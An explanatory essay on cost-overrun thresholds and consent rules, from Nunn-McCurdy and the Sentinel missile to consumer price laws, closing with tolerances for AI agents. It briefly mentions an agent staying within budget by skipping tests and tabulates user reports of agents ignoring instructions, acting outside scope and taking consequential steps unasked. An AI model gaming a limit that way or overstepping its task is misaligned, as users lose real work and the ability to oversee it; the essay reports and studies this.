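The LGM-35A Sentinel is a nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, which has been in service for about 50 years. In January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, puts the overrun at 37 per cent. That exceeds the 25 per cent threshold for growth over the current baseline, though not the 50 per cent threshold for growth over the original one. The warning came early, when the missile's first test flight was still more than three years away.

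In July 2024 the Pentagon certified the programme to continue and put its cost at about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate. That overrun was more than twice the one that had triggered the review. The *National Security Snapshot* (2026) from GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, still described $141 billion as a minimum and the actual cost as uncertain.

The Pentagon also rescinded Sentinel's Milestone B approval and the baselines that went with it, and ordered a restructuring. The most visible result is that the Air Force, which had intended to convert the old Minuteman silos, now plans to build new ones. Conversion "could not be carried forward" because of its cost and schedule risks, according to a government notice of October 2026 reported in The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. Merely raising the baseline to $141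 billion would have left this root cause of the cost growth in place.

The second decision, a new Milestone B approval, has taken much longer than the first. In September 2026 General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told reporters that the approval was on track, and Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* gave December as the possible date. Approval then would depend on a cost figure, but White also said, in Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026), "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now". He did expect the cost to stay within the range that officials had already discussed, though.

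Meanwhile, engineers have assembled an inert missile on a test pad in California, and the first flight, which GAO had listed for March 2028, is now planned earlier, for June 2027. On 2 December, Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel* reported that the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had announced the Air Force's approval of flight tests for 2027. There was still no public sign of a new Milestone B approval. Almost two and a half years after the certification, the Sentinel programme, at a cost of at least $141 billion, therefore appears to have no approved baseline for measuring further growth.

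Once the programme has a new baseline, cost growth will be measured from that figure. If the new baseline were $141 billion for the same number of missiles, the next critical breach would come at about $176 billion in constant dollars. That is 25 per cent above the new baseline and roughly 126 per cent above the 2020 estimate.

### NASA's rule, and who should decide

NASA's large projects have a similar limit, but Congress makes the final decision. Under section 30104 of title 51 of the US Code, NASA must report to Congress when a project's development cost is likely to exceed its baseline by 15 per cent or a milestone to slip by six months. If the cost growth will exceed 30 per cent, Congress has 18 months from that report to pass a law continuing the project. If it doesn't, NASA can then spend money on the project only to close it down.

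Both rules make termination the default. The important difference is that if Congress does nothing, a defence programme continues once the Secretary has certified it, while a NASA project ends.

The James Webb Space Telescope went through this twice, in slightly different forms. By 2011 its expected lifetime cost had grown from about $5 billion to $8.8 billion, and its launch had slipped from 2014 to 2018. The House committee responsible for NASA's budget proposed to cancel it. Congress eventually chose to continue, but the appropriations act for fiscal 2012 capped the cost of formulation and development at $8 billion. Under the act, any likely increase above the cap would count as crossing the 30 per cent threshold, so Congress had approved a new baseline with zero tolerance for cost growth.

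In 2018 NASA announced that developing the telescope would cost about $8.8 billion and that the launch would move to 2021. The new cost was only 10 per cent above the cap, too little to require a new law under the ordinary rule, but the special provision meant NASA had to go back to Congress. Congress could have stopped the project, but NASA had already spent most of the money and engineers had built most of the telescope, so stopping would have saved little and lost the telescope. Congress raised the cap in early 2019, and the telescope launched in December 2021.

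One proposal would bring defence closer to this model by requiring Congress to approve any programme that has a critical breach. The argument for it is similar to the one for not letting a PRINCE2 board extend its own limits. Congress authorised and funds the programme, but under Nunn-McCurdy it receives only a notice and a certificate, while the department responsible for the cost growth makes the new decision.

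One objection is that Congress already votes on the defence budget each year and can withdraw a programme's money at any time. An approval requirement would mainly stop it from letting a programme continue without an explicit decision. That could still be useful, because a vote to continue at a stated price leaves a clearer record than inaction. But NASA's rule treats an appropriation for the specific project as approval, and a similar provision for defence could make the decision easy to miss in a very long spending bill. Many members also represent districts where people build the weapon, so they may be no more willing than the Secretary to cancel it. The proposal would put the decision with the original approver, but it probably wouldn't lead to many more cancellations by itself.

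### The defence bills for 2026 and 2027

The thresholds and five conditions described above may have changed under the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the act overhauls how the Pentagon buys major systems and moves to managing them in portfolios. Taxpayers for Common Sense welcomed proposed Nunn-McCurdy reforms while the bills were before Congress, but it is unclear whether any reached the final act. An online copy of the U.S. Code contains the thresholds and conditions, but such copies can lag behind new laws.

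For fiscal 2027, the Senate has proposed a separate warning about contractors' prices in section 821, "Reporting of price increases", of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). No heading in the bill's part on acquisition mentions Nunn-McCurdy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Warren Targets Defense Price Gouging in Must-Pass Authorization* (2026), a contractor would have to notify the government if the price of a product or service rose more than 25 per cent above the agreed bid, or above what the Pentagon had paid within the past year. The contractor would also have to report a price 50 per cent above what the government had paid in the past five years.

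The two percentages match those for a critical breach and work similarly, with the lower one catching a sudden jump and the higher one a series of smaller rises. But the proposal concerns the price of individual items, which could double without much changing the unit cost of a whole aircraft. As reported, it would also require only a notice, with no presumption that the government would stop buying.

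HKA's *Government Contracts* lists a section with the same heading in the House's earlier bill, for fiscal 2026. The House passed its own bill for 2027 by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). The final text still seemed to be open in November, when the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubted whether it would include another contested reform, according to a report that appeared alongside Defense Daily's *Components' Test Site for LGM-35A Sentinel Finishes Construction at Vandenberg*.

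## Do thresholds restrain costs, and how do people get round them?

The Nunn-McCurdy thresholds have made large cost overruns visible, but there is only weak evidence that they have reduced overruns. Few breaches have led to a cancellation. Some managers have also changed what they buy or report to stay under a limit, so the number of breaches is an unreliable measure of how well the Pentagon controls its costs.

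### The breach record since 1997

GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009. The Pentagon had 134 major programmes over those years, so about a third breached at least once. Thirty-nine of the breaches were critical. Eighteen programmes breached more than once, and SBIRS High, a missile-warning satellite system, breached four times.

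Only two programmes clearly ended because the Pentagon declined to certify them after a critical breach: a Navy missile-defence system in 2001 and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008. Five others also ended after a breach, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. Serbu wrote for Federal News Radio that the law had ended a programme only once in 14 years, but that is true only of programmes with repeated breaches.

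Cancellation became the default in 2009, but it remained rare. By 2016 the Congressional Research Service had identified two programmes that ended after a critical breach under the new rule: a presidential helicopter (one of GAO's five uncertain cases) and a military radio.

Breaches themselves became less common. The periods in this table overlap, so the totals shouldn't be added together.

| Period | Breaches | Critical | Average per year | Source |
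|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 74 | 39 | 5.7 | GAO |
| 2007–2010 | 25 | 15 | 6.3 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2011 to mid-2015 | 12 | 9 | about 2.5 | Congressional Research Service |
| Ten years from 2012 | 24 | 12 | 2.4 | Congressional Research Service |

The second and third rows together make up the 37 breaches that the Pentagon listed for 2007 to 2015.

### Why fewer breaches may not mean better control

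The number of breaches can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to how well programmes are managed, so the fall that began soon after the 2009 reform may not be due to it. There were 17 breaches in 2005, for example, but 13 of them were measured against the original baseline, which Congress had only just added to the law. In 2001 there were 11, after none the year before. A new administration had just taken office, the Pentagon hadn't submitted its usual annual reports, and officials had begun funding several programmes at the higher figures that independent estimators recommended, which made the forecasts more honest but added to the number of breaches.

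The Congressional Research Service listed several possible causes of the later fall:

- tighter defence budgets;
- better cost estimates, partly because of the 2009 reform;
- fewer new programmes;
- the earlier cancellation or reduction of troubled programmes;
- a generation of better-trained acquisition staff; and
- unusually stable leadership in the Pentagon's acquisition office.

Some of these would count in favour of the 2009 reform as a whole, which did more than change the thresholds, but few analysts credited the Nunn-McCurdy Act itself.

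Having fewer programmes could also reduce breaches without any improvement in management, but this probably explains little of the fall. The number of major programmes fell from 85 in 2005 to 75 in the latest count. If each had remained as likely to breach, breaches would have fallen from 5.7 a year to about 5.0, but they fell to 2.4. The age of the programmes may matter more than their number, since old programmes that have already overrun may have fewer overruns left to report.

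Another possible cause is the growth of buying routes that the act doesn't cover. The main one is the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and equipment that the Pentagon intends to finish within five years. The law excludes these projects from its definition of a major defence acquisition programme, however much they cost. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) put the combined cost of 23 of the most expensive at $49 billion or more. Seven projects large enough to otherwise qualify as major programmes had newly joined the route.

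The middle tier doesn't explain the original fall in breaches. They had already become less common by 2011, and GAO's count of projects entering the middle tier starts in 2018. The route is also still small. Its $49 billion equals about 2 per cent of the $2.4 trillion that the Pentagon plans to spend on its costliest weapons, although that $49 billion leaves out follow-on work planned for many of the projects. The route may well hold down the number of breaches in future.

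Costs are still growing. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data in the 2026 assessment, 46 reported an increase over the previous year. These are total costs, so some of the increases come from larger orders rather than higher unit costs. The assessment notes that the Pentagon issued no comprehensive acquisition reports for fiscal 2024, which makes recent trends harder to follow.

### An estimate of the law's own effect

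Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers (2010), in *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment on Unit-Cost-Growth of Defense Acquisition Projects*, looked for research on what the law had achieved and found only one published article with an estimate. In that article, Smirnoff and Hicks (2008) tried to separate the law's effect from other influences on cost. They concluded that the law reduced procurement overruns by 15 per cent between 1982 and 1986 and had no effect on overruns in research and development. If the 15 per cent is a proportion of the overrun, the law would have reduced a 40 per cent procurement overrun to 34 per cent.

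That would be a useful saving on programmes of this size, but the estimate covers only the first few years of the law, and weapons programmes often last for decades. The Pentagon was also going through many other reforms at around the same time, and Gansler and colleagues point out that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Most other research on acquisition reform has found no substantial improvement in cost performance.

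They concluded that the law did not seem to have any significant impact between 1982 and 2006. They relied partly on a RAND study of how much development costs had grown five years after a programme entered full development. Average growth was about 50 per cent for programmes of the 1970s, 35 per cent for those of the 1980s, and 50 per cent again for those of the 1990s. The dip in the 1980s largely disappears when the comparison allows for the changing mix of aircraft, satellites and missiles, which puts growth at between 50 and 60 per cent throughout.

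This doesn't contradict the 15 per cent estimate, which was for procurement; no effect was found on development. Nor does it prove that the act achieved nothing, because overruns might have been worse without it. A better test would compare major programmes with those just too small for the act to cover, but the public reports that Gansler and colleagues used cover only major programmes.

### Ways round a threshold

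Managers could avoid a breach by inflating the baseline. If they expect an aircraft to cost $100 million and win approval for $120 million, a critical breach comes at $150 million, 50 per cent more than they expected. There seems to be no well-documented case of this among the major defence programmes. The usual fault is underestimation. GAO reported that initial estimates of development costs were often too low, by 30 to 40 per cent in some cases. A low estimate helps a programme win approval, and that incentive is apparently stronger than the wish for a comfortable margin later.

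Raising the baseline after approval was much more common. Congress meant its 2006 amendment to stop this, but the amendment also let the Pentagon replace a programme's original baseline with its current baseline as of 6 January 2006. Gansler and colleagues found that, at the time, unit costs had grown enough to count as a breach in 40 of the 85 major programmes. Twenty-five of these were more than 50 per cent over their original baselines, but the Pentagon didn't report them as breaches because those baselines had been replaced.

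Another method is to buy less. According to a media report cited by the Congressional Research Service, the manager of the Marine Corps's AH-1Z attack helicopter programme said the programme had cut a planned purchase from 105 helicopters to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". A smaller order usually raises unit cost, as it did for the Small Diameter Bomb. A cut lowers the average only if the units removed cost more than the average, which can happen when a programme mixes new aircraft with cheaper rebuilt ones. Conversely, the average cost of the Army's Apache Block III programme, which was rebuilding old helicopters, rose when it added 56 newly built ones.

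The law would also not account for a reduction in what each unit can do, because a helicopter without a planned sensor still counts as one helicopter. Similarly, the agent converting the web shop's code could stay within $20 by skipping the tests.

Managers who can't avoid a breach may still be able to influence how it is explained. The Apache programme blamed its 2009 breach mainly on the addition of 56 new helicopters, but the Pentagon's independent cost office estimated that it would have had a critical breach even without them. The DDG-1000 destroyer programme attributed its breach to a cut from ten ships to three. The Pentagon's root-cause analysis found that the cut mattered, but also that the programme had tried to incorporate ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start. These cases, both described by GAO, show why someone other than the programme's manager needs to judge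 the cause under the later exception for changes in quantity.

Moving work into an exempt category avoids the threshold altogether. The middle tier has this effect, although its stated purpose is speed and there is no direct evidence that managers choose it to escape Nunn-McCurdy. GAO found that 18 of the 40 projects that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, which are a common source of overruns. A project may later transfer to the ordinary route and receive its first official cost estimate there, so any earlier cost growth would presumably never count against its original baseline. Two projects had transferred by 2026, but neither had yet provided an estimate.

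Managers can also leave a forecast unchanged after the facts behind it have moved. The best recent examples concern schedules, which Nunn-McCurdy doesn't limit. In its 2026 assessment, GAO found eight programmes that had delayed tests or production decisions without officially delaying the date when the weapon would be ready for use by a similar amount. The Columbia-class submarine's official date had slipped by six months, although the programme expected the first submarine at least 18 months later than the contract required. There may be innocent explanations, such as spare time in the original schedule. But PRINCE2 has the same weakness when it relies on a manager's own forecasts, because a forecast trigger works only if someone updates the forecast.

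### Contracts just below a limit

Avoidance is hard to prove from a single case because a manager can usually give another reason for the decision. Economists therefore search large numbers of contracts for an unusual cluster just below a limit, which they call bunching. Suppose a town signs about 100 contracts in each price band of $10,000, but 160 in the band just below an approval limit and 40 in the band just above it. Ordinary differences in the town's needs would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so officials have probably lowered some estimates or split some purchases to avoid the stricter procedure.

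A Czech reform allowed officials to choose which firms could compete for contracts whose expected value was below certain limits. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then bunched just below those limits. These contracts were also more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which suggests that at least some officials were not just avoiding paperwork.

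Yet giving officials more discretion doesn't always produce worse results. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) studies public works in Italy, where buyers had more say over whom to invite when a contract fell below a set value. It compares contracts just below that value with contracts just above it, which should otherwise be similar. Discretion lets a buyer reward good work by inviting a builder back. With more of it, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the measured outcomes were no worse and may have been better.

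The two findings are compatible, since discretion can help an honest buyer choose a reliable firm and a dishonest one favour a friend. Comparing contracts on either side of a limit works only if officials haven't deliberately sorted them there, and the Czech study found evidence that they had. Both studies concern the initial award of a contract, so they provide little direct evidence about cost growth after approval. They do suggest that a limit should come with some check on contracts valued just below it, and that a stricter procedure above it must be worth its cost.

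### Does the notice come too late?

Under Nunn-McCurdy, up to 255 days can pass between a manager's suspicion of a critical breach and the Secretary's certification, and critics often complain about this delay. It is only about 6 per cent of the time major programmes now take to deliver a first usable capability, which averages more than 12 years.

A more serious problem is that the breach itself tends to come late. Nearly 40 per cent of the breaches between 1997 and 2009 happened after the decision to start production, when there are fewer ways to restructure a programme. Between 2007 and 2015, 20 out of 37 did. The Congressional Research Service gives two likely reasons. Costs usually grow most during engineering and development, but the cumulative increase may not cross the threshold until production. The Pentagon may also cut the order during production, which raises the unit cost.

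In March 2011, Michael Sullivan, a director at GAO, told a Senate subcommittee that the law's effect was limited because programmes generally had significant problems by the time they breached. *DOD Cost Overruns* (Sullivan 2011), his published testimony, recommended more work before a programme starts, including realistic estimates and proven technology. Serbu reported that Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon acquisition official, made a similar point at the hearing. Kendall said the department had spent years on a project before facing the fact that it was unaffordable, at around the time a breach would occur, and he called that "way too late".

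Representative McCurdy's original argument partly answers this objection. If managers fear the embarrassment of a breach, they may control costs years before one happens, and a slow certificate at the end would matter less. The AH-1Z case suggests that the threshold can influence decisions in advance, though Congress did not intend it to lead to cuts in orders. The Virginia-class submarine programme is a better example. It had two breaches between 1997 and 2009, but Gansler and colleagues describe how it also cut costs substantially, which can help a programme avoid a breach. Their opposite example is SBIRS High, where the threat of a breach did not improve results.

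It is hard to know which example is more typical. Eighty-seven of the 134 major programmes never breached between 1997 and 2009. Any that the law deterred from breaching would be among them, but so would programmes that were easy to build or too new to have overrun. The record is less encouraging for the 47 that did breach, since 18 of them breached again. Gansler and colleagues also doubted that a law which so rarely ended a programme could deter many managers.

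Measuring research and development costs alone can give an earlier warning, because they rise sooner. When GAO applied the limits for growth over the original baseline to these costs, it found that thirteen programmes that had never breached would have crossed a limit, nine of them at the critical level. This measure also avoids most of the distortion from changes in order size. However, a large percentage rise in development costs can be a small part of the total cost, so some of the extra warnings might not deserve much attention.

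The Pentagon's Joint Staff kept the existing measure but added lower limits. It began reviewing some programmes when their estimated cost exceeded the current baseline by 10 per cent or the original baseline by 25 per cent, before they reached the legal thresholds of 15 and 30 per cent. If a programme's overrun against the current baseline grew from 10 to 15 per cent over two years, its managers would have that long to act before Congress heard about it. In 2011, officials told GAO that it was too early to know whether the reviews prevented critical breaches, but they thought this was possible.

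## When must a customer agree again because the price has risen?

In California, a car-repair shop needs the customer's agreement before charging more than its estimate. In the European Union, a traveller who has booked a package holiday may have to accept a rise of up to 8 per cent. Other rules set a vaguer limit, or let the price rise and make the seller refund the excess. The approvers described so far, boards, senior officials and Congress, have staff to examine a forecast, but a customer often can't tell whether the extra work is necessary. The same is true of many people who use AI agents.

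### Car repairs in California

Section 9884.9 of California's Business and Professions Code, as printed in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), requires a repair shop to give a written estimate for parts and labour and get the customer's authorization before starting work. If the estimate proves too low, the shop can't charge more unless the customer consents, orally or in writing, after the shop discovers the problem and before it does the extra work. A line in the original paperwork agreeing to "any further repairs necessary" therefore wouldn't be enough. California last amended the section in 2018, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 9884.9*.

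Suppose a driver approves $600 for new front brakes. The mechanic takes the wheels off and finds a leaking part that would cost another $150 to replace. According to the state's Bureau of Automotive Repair, the regulations require the shop to describe the additional parts and labour, price them, give a revised total of $750, and record the driver's authorization. If she doesn't answer her phone, the shop can't replace the part and add it to the bill.

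Some changes of scope also need fresh approval, however small they are. If the customer has approved an itemised list of parts and labour, the shop can't change the repair method or the parts without authorisation, even if the total stays at $600.

A customer who expects to be hard to reach can name someone else, in writing, to approve additional repairs. The Bureau of Automotive Repair says this person can't be the repair shop or, in a claim for bodywork, the insurer. Otherwise the party that profits from the extra work could approve it. The customer can also agree by phone or electronically, provided the shop documents it. Justia's *California Code of Regulations* (2018) requires the shop to keep any supporting messages with the job's records.

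Waiting is a burden on the shop, which may have a half-dismantled car taking up space in its workshop. The customer can refuse the extra $150, but she still isn't in a strong position, because she may have no second opinion and no easy way to take the car elsewhere.

### Online payments in the EU

European banks use software to enforce a similar rule for online payments. They often have to confirm a payment with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and the customer's phone, a process EU law calls strong customer authentication. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the customer must see the amount and the payee, and the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee, so approving €80 for a grocer does not approve €81 for the grocer or €80 for anyone else.

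This is awkward when nobody knows the final amount yet. The European Banking Federation, which represents banks, raised the problem with the EU's banking regulator, the European Banking Authority, whose *Dynamic linking* contains the question and the answer. For example, a customer orders groceries in the evening, and a worker weighs the vegetables and replaces missing items at perhaps four in the morning. If the total has gone up, the customer is not there to authenticate again, so the order may be delayed or abandoned.

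The federation argued that a customer who knows the amount may vary has already agreed to a reasonable increase. Customers would still have had some protection, because EU payment law separately gives them a refund if the final amount exceeds what they could reasonably have expected. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry, argued in its *Position on transaction amount tolerance for dynamic linking* that the link to an exact amount exists to stop criminals from intercepting and altering payments, and that a second authentication adds no security to a card payment the customer has already confirmed.

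The European Banking Authority did not accept this. If the final amount is higher than the customer agreed to, the bank must authenticate the customer again or decline the payment. If it is the same or lower, the payment can go ahead.

The grocer can therefore ask the customer to authenticate a maximum of €90 for an order that will probably cost €80. A final bill of €86 goes through and a bill of €91 doesn't. This has the practical effect of a €10 tolerance, but the customer sees the maximum and approves it beforehand. The federation had also objected that blocking the maximum in a customer's account ties up money, but the regulator's answer applies whether or not the bank blocks the funds. The grocer still has to choose a maximum high enough to cover most surprises and low enough not to alarm the customer. (AI agents that pay on a user's behalf raise the same problem, and their spending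 limits come later.)

A bank may skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier online payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. On a literal reading, someone making a series of €30 purchases would have to authenticate on the fifth if the bank uses the €100 limit and on the seventh if it uses the five-payment limit. The cumulative limit serves the same purpose as the stage limit on a PRINCE2 change budget.

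The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. In April 2026, member states' ambassadors approved a reform that covers strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expected formal adoption by early summer, followed by an implementation period.

### Package holidays and the 8 per cent limit

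The EU's Package Travel Directive covers holidays that combine at least two kinds of travel service, such as a flight and a hotel. Under Article 10, the organiser can raise the price after booking only if the contract allows it and explains how to calculate the change. The rise must also result directly from changes in the cost of fuel or other power, in taxes or fees imposed by third parties, or in exchange rates.

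The organiser must notify the traveller of any price increase at least 20 days before the holiday starts, with a reason and a calculation. On a €2,000 holiday, the traveller has to pay an increase of up to €160. If the increase is larger, Article 11, *Alteration of other package travel contract terms*, lets the traveller accept the new price or withdraw without a fee, within a reasonable period set by the organiser. The traveller has the same choice if the organiser has to make a significant change to the main features of the trip, whether or not the price changes.

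If the traveller doesn't reply, the directive leaves the consequences to national law, and the organiser has to explain them in its notice. In Germany, section 651g of the Civil Code treats silence after the deadline as acceptance. A traveller there who misses an email could therefore owe 12 per cent more for a holiday without having agreed to the increase. If the law treated silence as refusal, the same traveller would lose the holiday.

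Withdrawal also protects travellers less than it may seem. If an organiser raises its price because fuel has become more expensive, its competitors probably face higher fuel costs too. The organiser also has up to 14 days after the contract ends to refund the traveller. If it sends the notice on the last permitted day and the traveller withdraws at once, the money may arrive only six days before the planned departure.

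An organiser that reserves the right to raise the price must also pass on any fall in the same costs, less its actual administrative expenses. The directive doesn't specify what happens if an organiser raises the price by 5 per cent twice. Adding the two increases together seems the sensible reading, because otherwise the organiser could avoid the limit through a series of small increases, as defence programmes once could.

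A revision of the directive entered into force on 28 May 2026 (European Commission, *Package travel*, 2026). It does not change Article 10 or 11, and the new information form for travellers, published on EUR-Lex, repeats the 8 per cent limit. Member states must apply the revised rules from 29 March 2029.

The revision is stricter about silence when a trip is cancelled. The organiser may offer a voucher instead of a refund, but the traveller must accept it expressly. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2026/… of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that acceptance "cannot be implied". It isn't obvious why giving up a refund should need express agreement when, in some countries, paying a much higher price does not.

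### A "substantial" overrun in Germany

Section 649 of the German Civil Code covers work based on a cost estimate that the contractor has not guaranteed. A contractor who expects to exceed the estimate substantially must notify the customer without undue delay. The customer can then end the contract and pay only for the work already done, plus any expenses not included in the price of that work.

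The code gives no figure for "substantial". Courts and legal commentators have generally placed the limit between 10 and 25 per cent, often at 15 to 20, depending on the circumstances. For a €10,000 roof repair, the duty to notify might therefore begin when the forecast reaches €11,000, or not until it reaches €12,500. Below the limit, the customer has no special right to end the contract and normally pays the extra.

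As in PRINCE2, the duty to warn arises when an overrun is forecast, so the customer can learn of it while there is still work left to cancel. A contractor who gives no warning may owe compensation. But the customer may have to show that they would have ended the contract if told in time, and the finished roof also has value, so the amount of compensation can be hard to establish.

If the contractor gives notice and the customer doesn't respond, the contract continues and the customer can expect to pay the higher price. Section 649 therefore gives the customer a right to end the contract but doesn't require the customer to approve the increase.

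### An early warning in US government contracts

The US government uses a "Limitation of Cost" clause in contracts that reimburse a contractor's costs. The standard text dates from 1984, but newer contracts may word it differently because the government began rewriting its procurement regulations in 2025. Although the customer is an expert, the clause is useful because it requires the contractor to warn the government before the money runs out, even if the work is going to plan.

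The contractor must notify the contracting officer in writing if the costs so far, plus those expected in the next 60 days, will exceed 75 per cent of the estimate. If S is the amount spent, F the expected spending over the next 60 days and E the estimate, the contractor must send a notice when

S + F > 0.75 × E

Suppose the estimate is $1 million and the contractor has spent $600,000, with costs running at $80,000 a month. Spending will reach $760,000 in 60 days, so the notice is due now. At that rate the remaining money will last five months, which gives the government time to decide whether to provide more.

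The contractor must also give notice when it has reason to believe that the total cost will be greater, or substantially less, than the estimate. A contractor that has spent only $200,000 but now expects a total of $1.3 million must give notice without waiting for the 75 per cent mark. In either case, the notice must include a revised estimate of the total.

If the government doesn't respond, it owes nothing above $1 million, and the contractor can stop work at that figure even if the job is unfinished. Only a written increase from the contracting officer changes this. An encouraging remark from another official doesn't count, and a contractor who relies on one may never recover the extra cost.

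### Refunds on US mortgages

A US mortgage lender must send the borrower an estimate of the loan's costs within three business days of receiving an application. Regulation Z, the federal rule on lending disclosures, then limits how far many of those costs can rise by the time the borrower signs:

- The lender's own fees and transfer taxes can't rise at all. The same is true of services that the borrower wasn't allowed to shop around for.
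- Official recording fees, and services from outside companies on the lender's list where the borrower could have shopped around, can rise by 10 per cent in total.
- Some costs, such as property insurance, have no percentage limit, but the lender must have estimated them in good faith from the best information reasonably available.

The 10 per cent limit applies to the combined amount. If the lender estimated $400 for a survey and $1,600 for other services in this group, the limit is $2,200. The survey could cost $500, a rise of 25 per cent, without a breach if the rest stayed at $1,600. If the total came to $2,350, the lender would have to refund $150 within 60 days after the closing.

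The borrower doesn't have to notice the breach or ask for anything, which suits a transaction with dozens of fees, few of which most borrowers could judge. It also gives the lender a reason to estimate carefully, but also to estimate high. The lender can revise the estimate for certain reasons, including a change the borrower requested or new information about the borrower's income. Later costs are then judged against the revised figures, which amounts to rebaselining.

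For a few changes, a refund alone is not enough. The borrower must receive a final statement of the loan's terms at least three business days before signing. A new three-day wait begins if the type of loan changes, if the lender adds a penalty for early repayment, or if the annual percentage rate, a measure of the yearly cost of borrowing, moves outside its permitted margin (an eighth of a percentage point for most loans). Many other increases don't restart the wait. The wait gives the borrower time to read the new terms and possibly back out.

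### Who pays when the customer says nothing

| Rule | Limit | Who must act, and when | If the customer stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California car repairs | Anything above the estimate | The shop gives a revised total and gets consent before the extra work | The shop can't charge for the extra work |
| EU online card payments | Anything above the amount the customer authenticated | The bank authenticates the customer again or declines the payment | The higher payment fails |
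| EU package holidays | More than 8 per cent | The organiser gives notice at least 20 days before the start, and the traveller accepts or withdraws | National law decides; in Germany, the traveller has accepted |
| German cost estimates | A "substantial" overrun, often 15–20 per cent | The contractor gives notice as soon as the overrun is expected | The work continues and the price rises |
| US Limitation of Cost clause | 75 per cent of the estimate within 60 days, or a changed total | The contractor gives written notice with a new estimate | The government owes nothing above the estimate, and the contractor may stop there |
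| US mortgage fees | 0 or 10 per cent, depending on the fee | The lender refunds the excess within 60 days after closing | The lender still owes the refund |

The last column probably matters as much as the percentages. A right to withdraw helps only customers who read the notice, understand it and have another provider to turn to. A consent requirement protects inattentive customers from the extra charge, but they may get the work late or not at all. A refund protects their money without delaying the work, but they never get to decide whether the service was worth the new price.

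Refunds also work only for harm that money can repair. A lender can return $150, but it's harder for a mechanic to put things right after fitting the wrong engine, or for a travel company after moving a wedding party to another island. That is a reason to require consent for changes of scope even where a refund would be enough for changes of price.

### Percentages, fixed sums and open standards

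A percentage limit is easy to calculate, and the increase it allows grows with the size of the purchase. But the same percentage can be trivial for one customer and serious for another. The 8 per cent limit allows an increase of €40 on one person's €500 holiday and €640 on a family's €8,000 holiday, although the family may be no better able to afford the extra.

Under any exact limit, two nearly identical prices can also have very different consequences. A traveller who booked a €2,000 holiday must accept a rise of €160 but can withdraw if the rise is €161. An organiser with costs to pass on therefore has a reason to stop at €160, much as Czech officials kept contracts just below their limits. If the rise exceeds the limit, even customers who regret booking for some unrelated reason can leave without the usual fee.

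With a fixed sum, the customer knows how much money is at risk without doing any arithmetic. The €30 limit for online payments works partly because the payments it covers are all small. In house repairs, the same limit would make the builder phone the customer about purchases as small as a box of tiles. Inflation also makes a fixed sum stricter each year unless someone updates it, so the seller has to stop and ask for approval more often.

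An open standard such as "substantial" can allow for circumstances that a fixed number leaves no room for, such as how uncertain the work was at the start. It is also harder to exploit by stopping just below the limit, because nobody knows exactly where the limit is. But that uncertainty may also lead a cautious contractor to send a warning at 10 per cent and lose the customer over an increase that a court would have considered ordinary. A customer whose bill is 18 per cent above the estimate may need a lawyer to find out whether the contractor should have warned them, which makes little sense if the disputed amount is €1,800.

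The European Parliament and Council of the EU faced a similar choice when they revised the travel rules and defined which combinations of services count as a package. The old test was whether extras such as a concert or a ski pass made up "a significant proportion" of the value. They replaced this with "at least 25 %" to make the law more certain. That test determines who gets protection at all, and traders need an answer for thousands of bookings at once. A German roofer and a customer who want more certainty than the word "substantial" gives them can agree on a guaranteed estimate, but the roofer will probably charge for taking the risk.

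## What can be measured on an AI agent's run, and can a breach be forecast?

A program that runs an AI agent can record the money the agent spends, the files it changes and most other things a tolerance might cover. Predicting the final figures is much harder, especially before the work starts. One way scope is easier than cost is that an agent usually has to name a file before changing it, so the program can often catch a breach of scope just before it happens.

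### What users complain about

Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight communities on Reddit, a discussion website. The posts dated from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers were looking for agents that had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, and they left out cases where an agent simply wasn't capable of the work. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The eight categories that bear most directly on tolerances make up about two thirds of the total:

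| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the plan or the expected course of work | 763 | 11.5% |
| Used far more resources than the user expected | 603 | 9.1% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Stopped before finishing | 301 | 4.5% |
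| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 81 | 1.2% |

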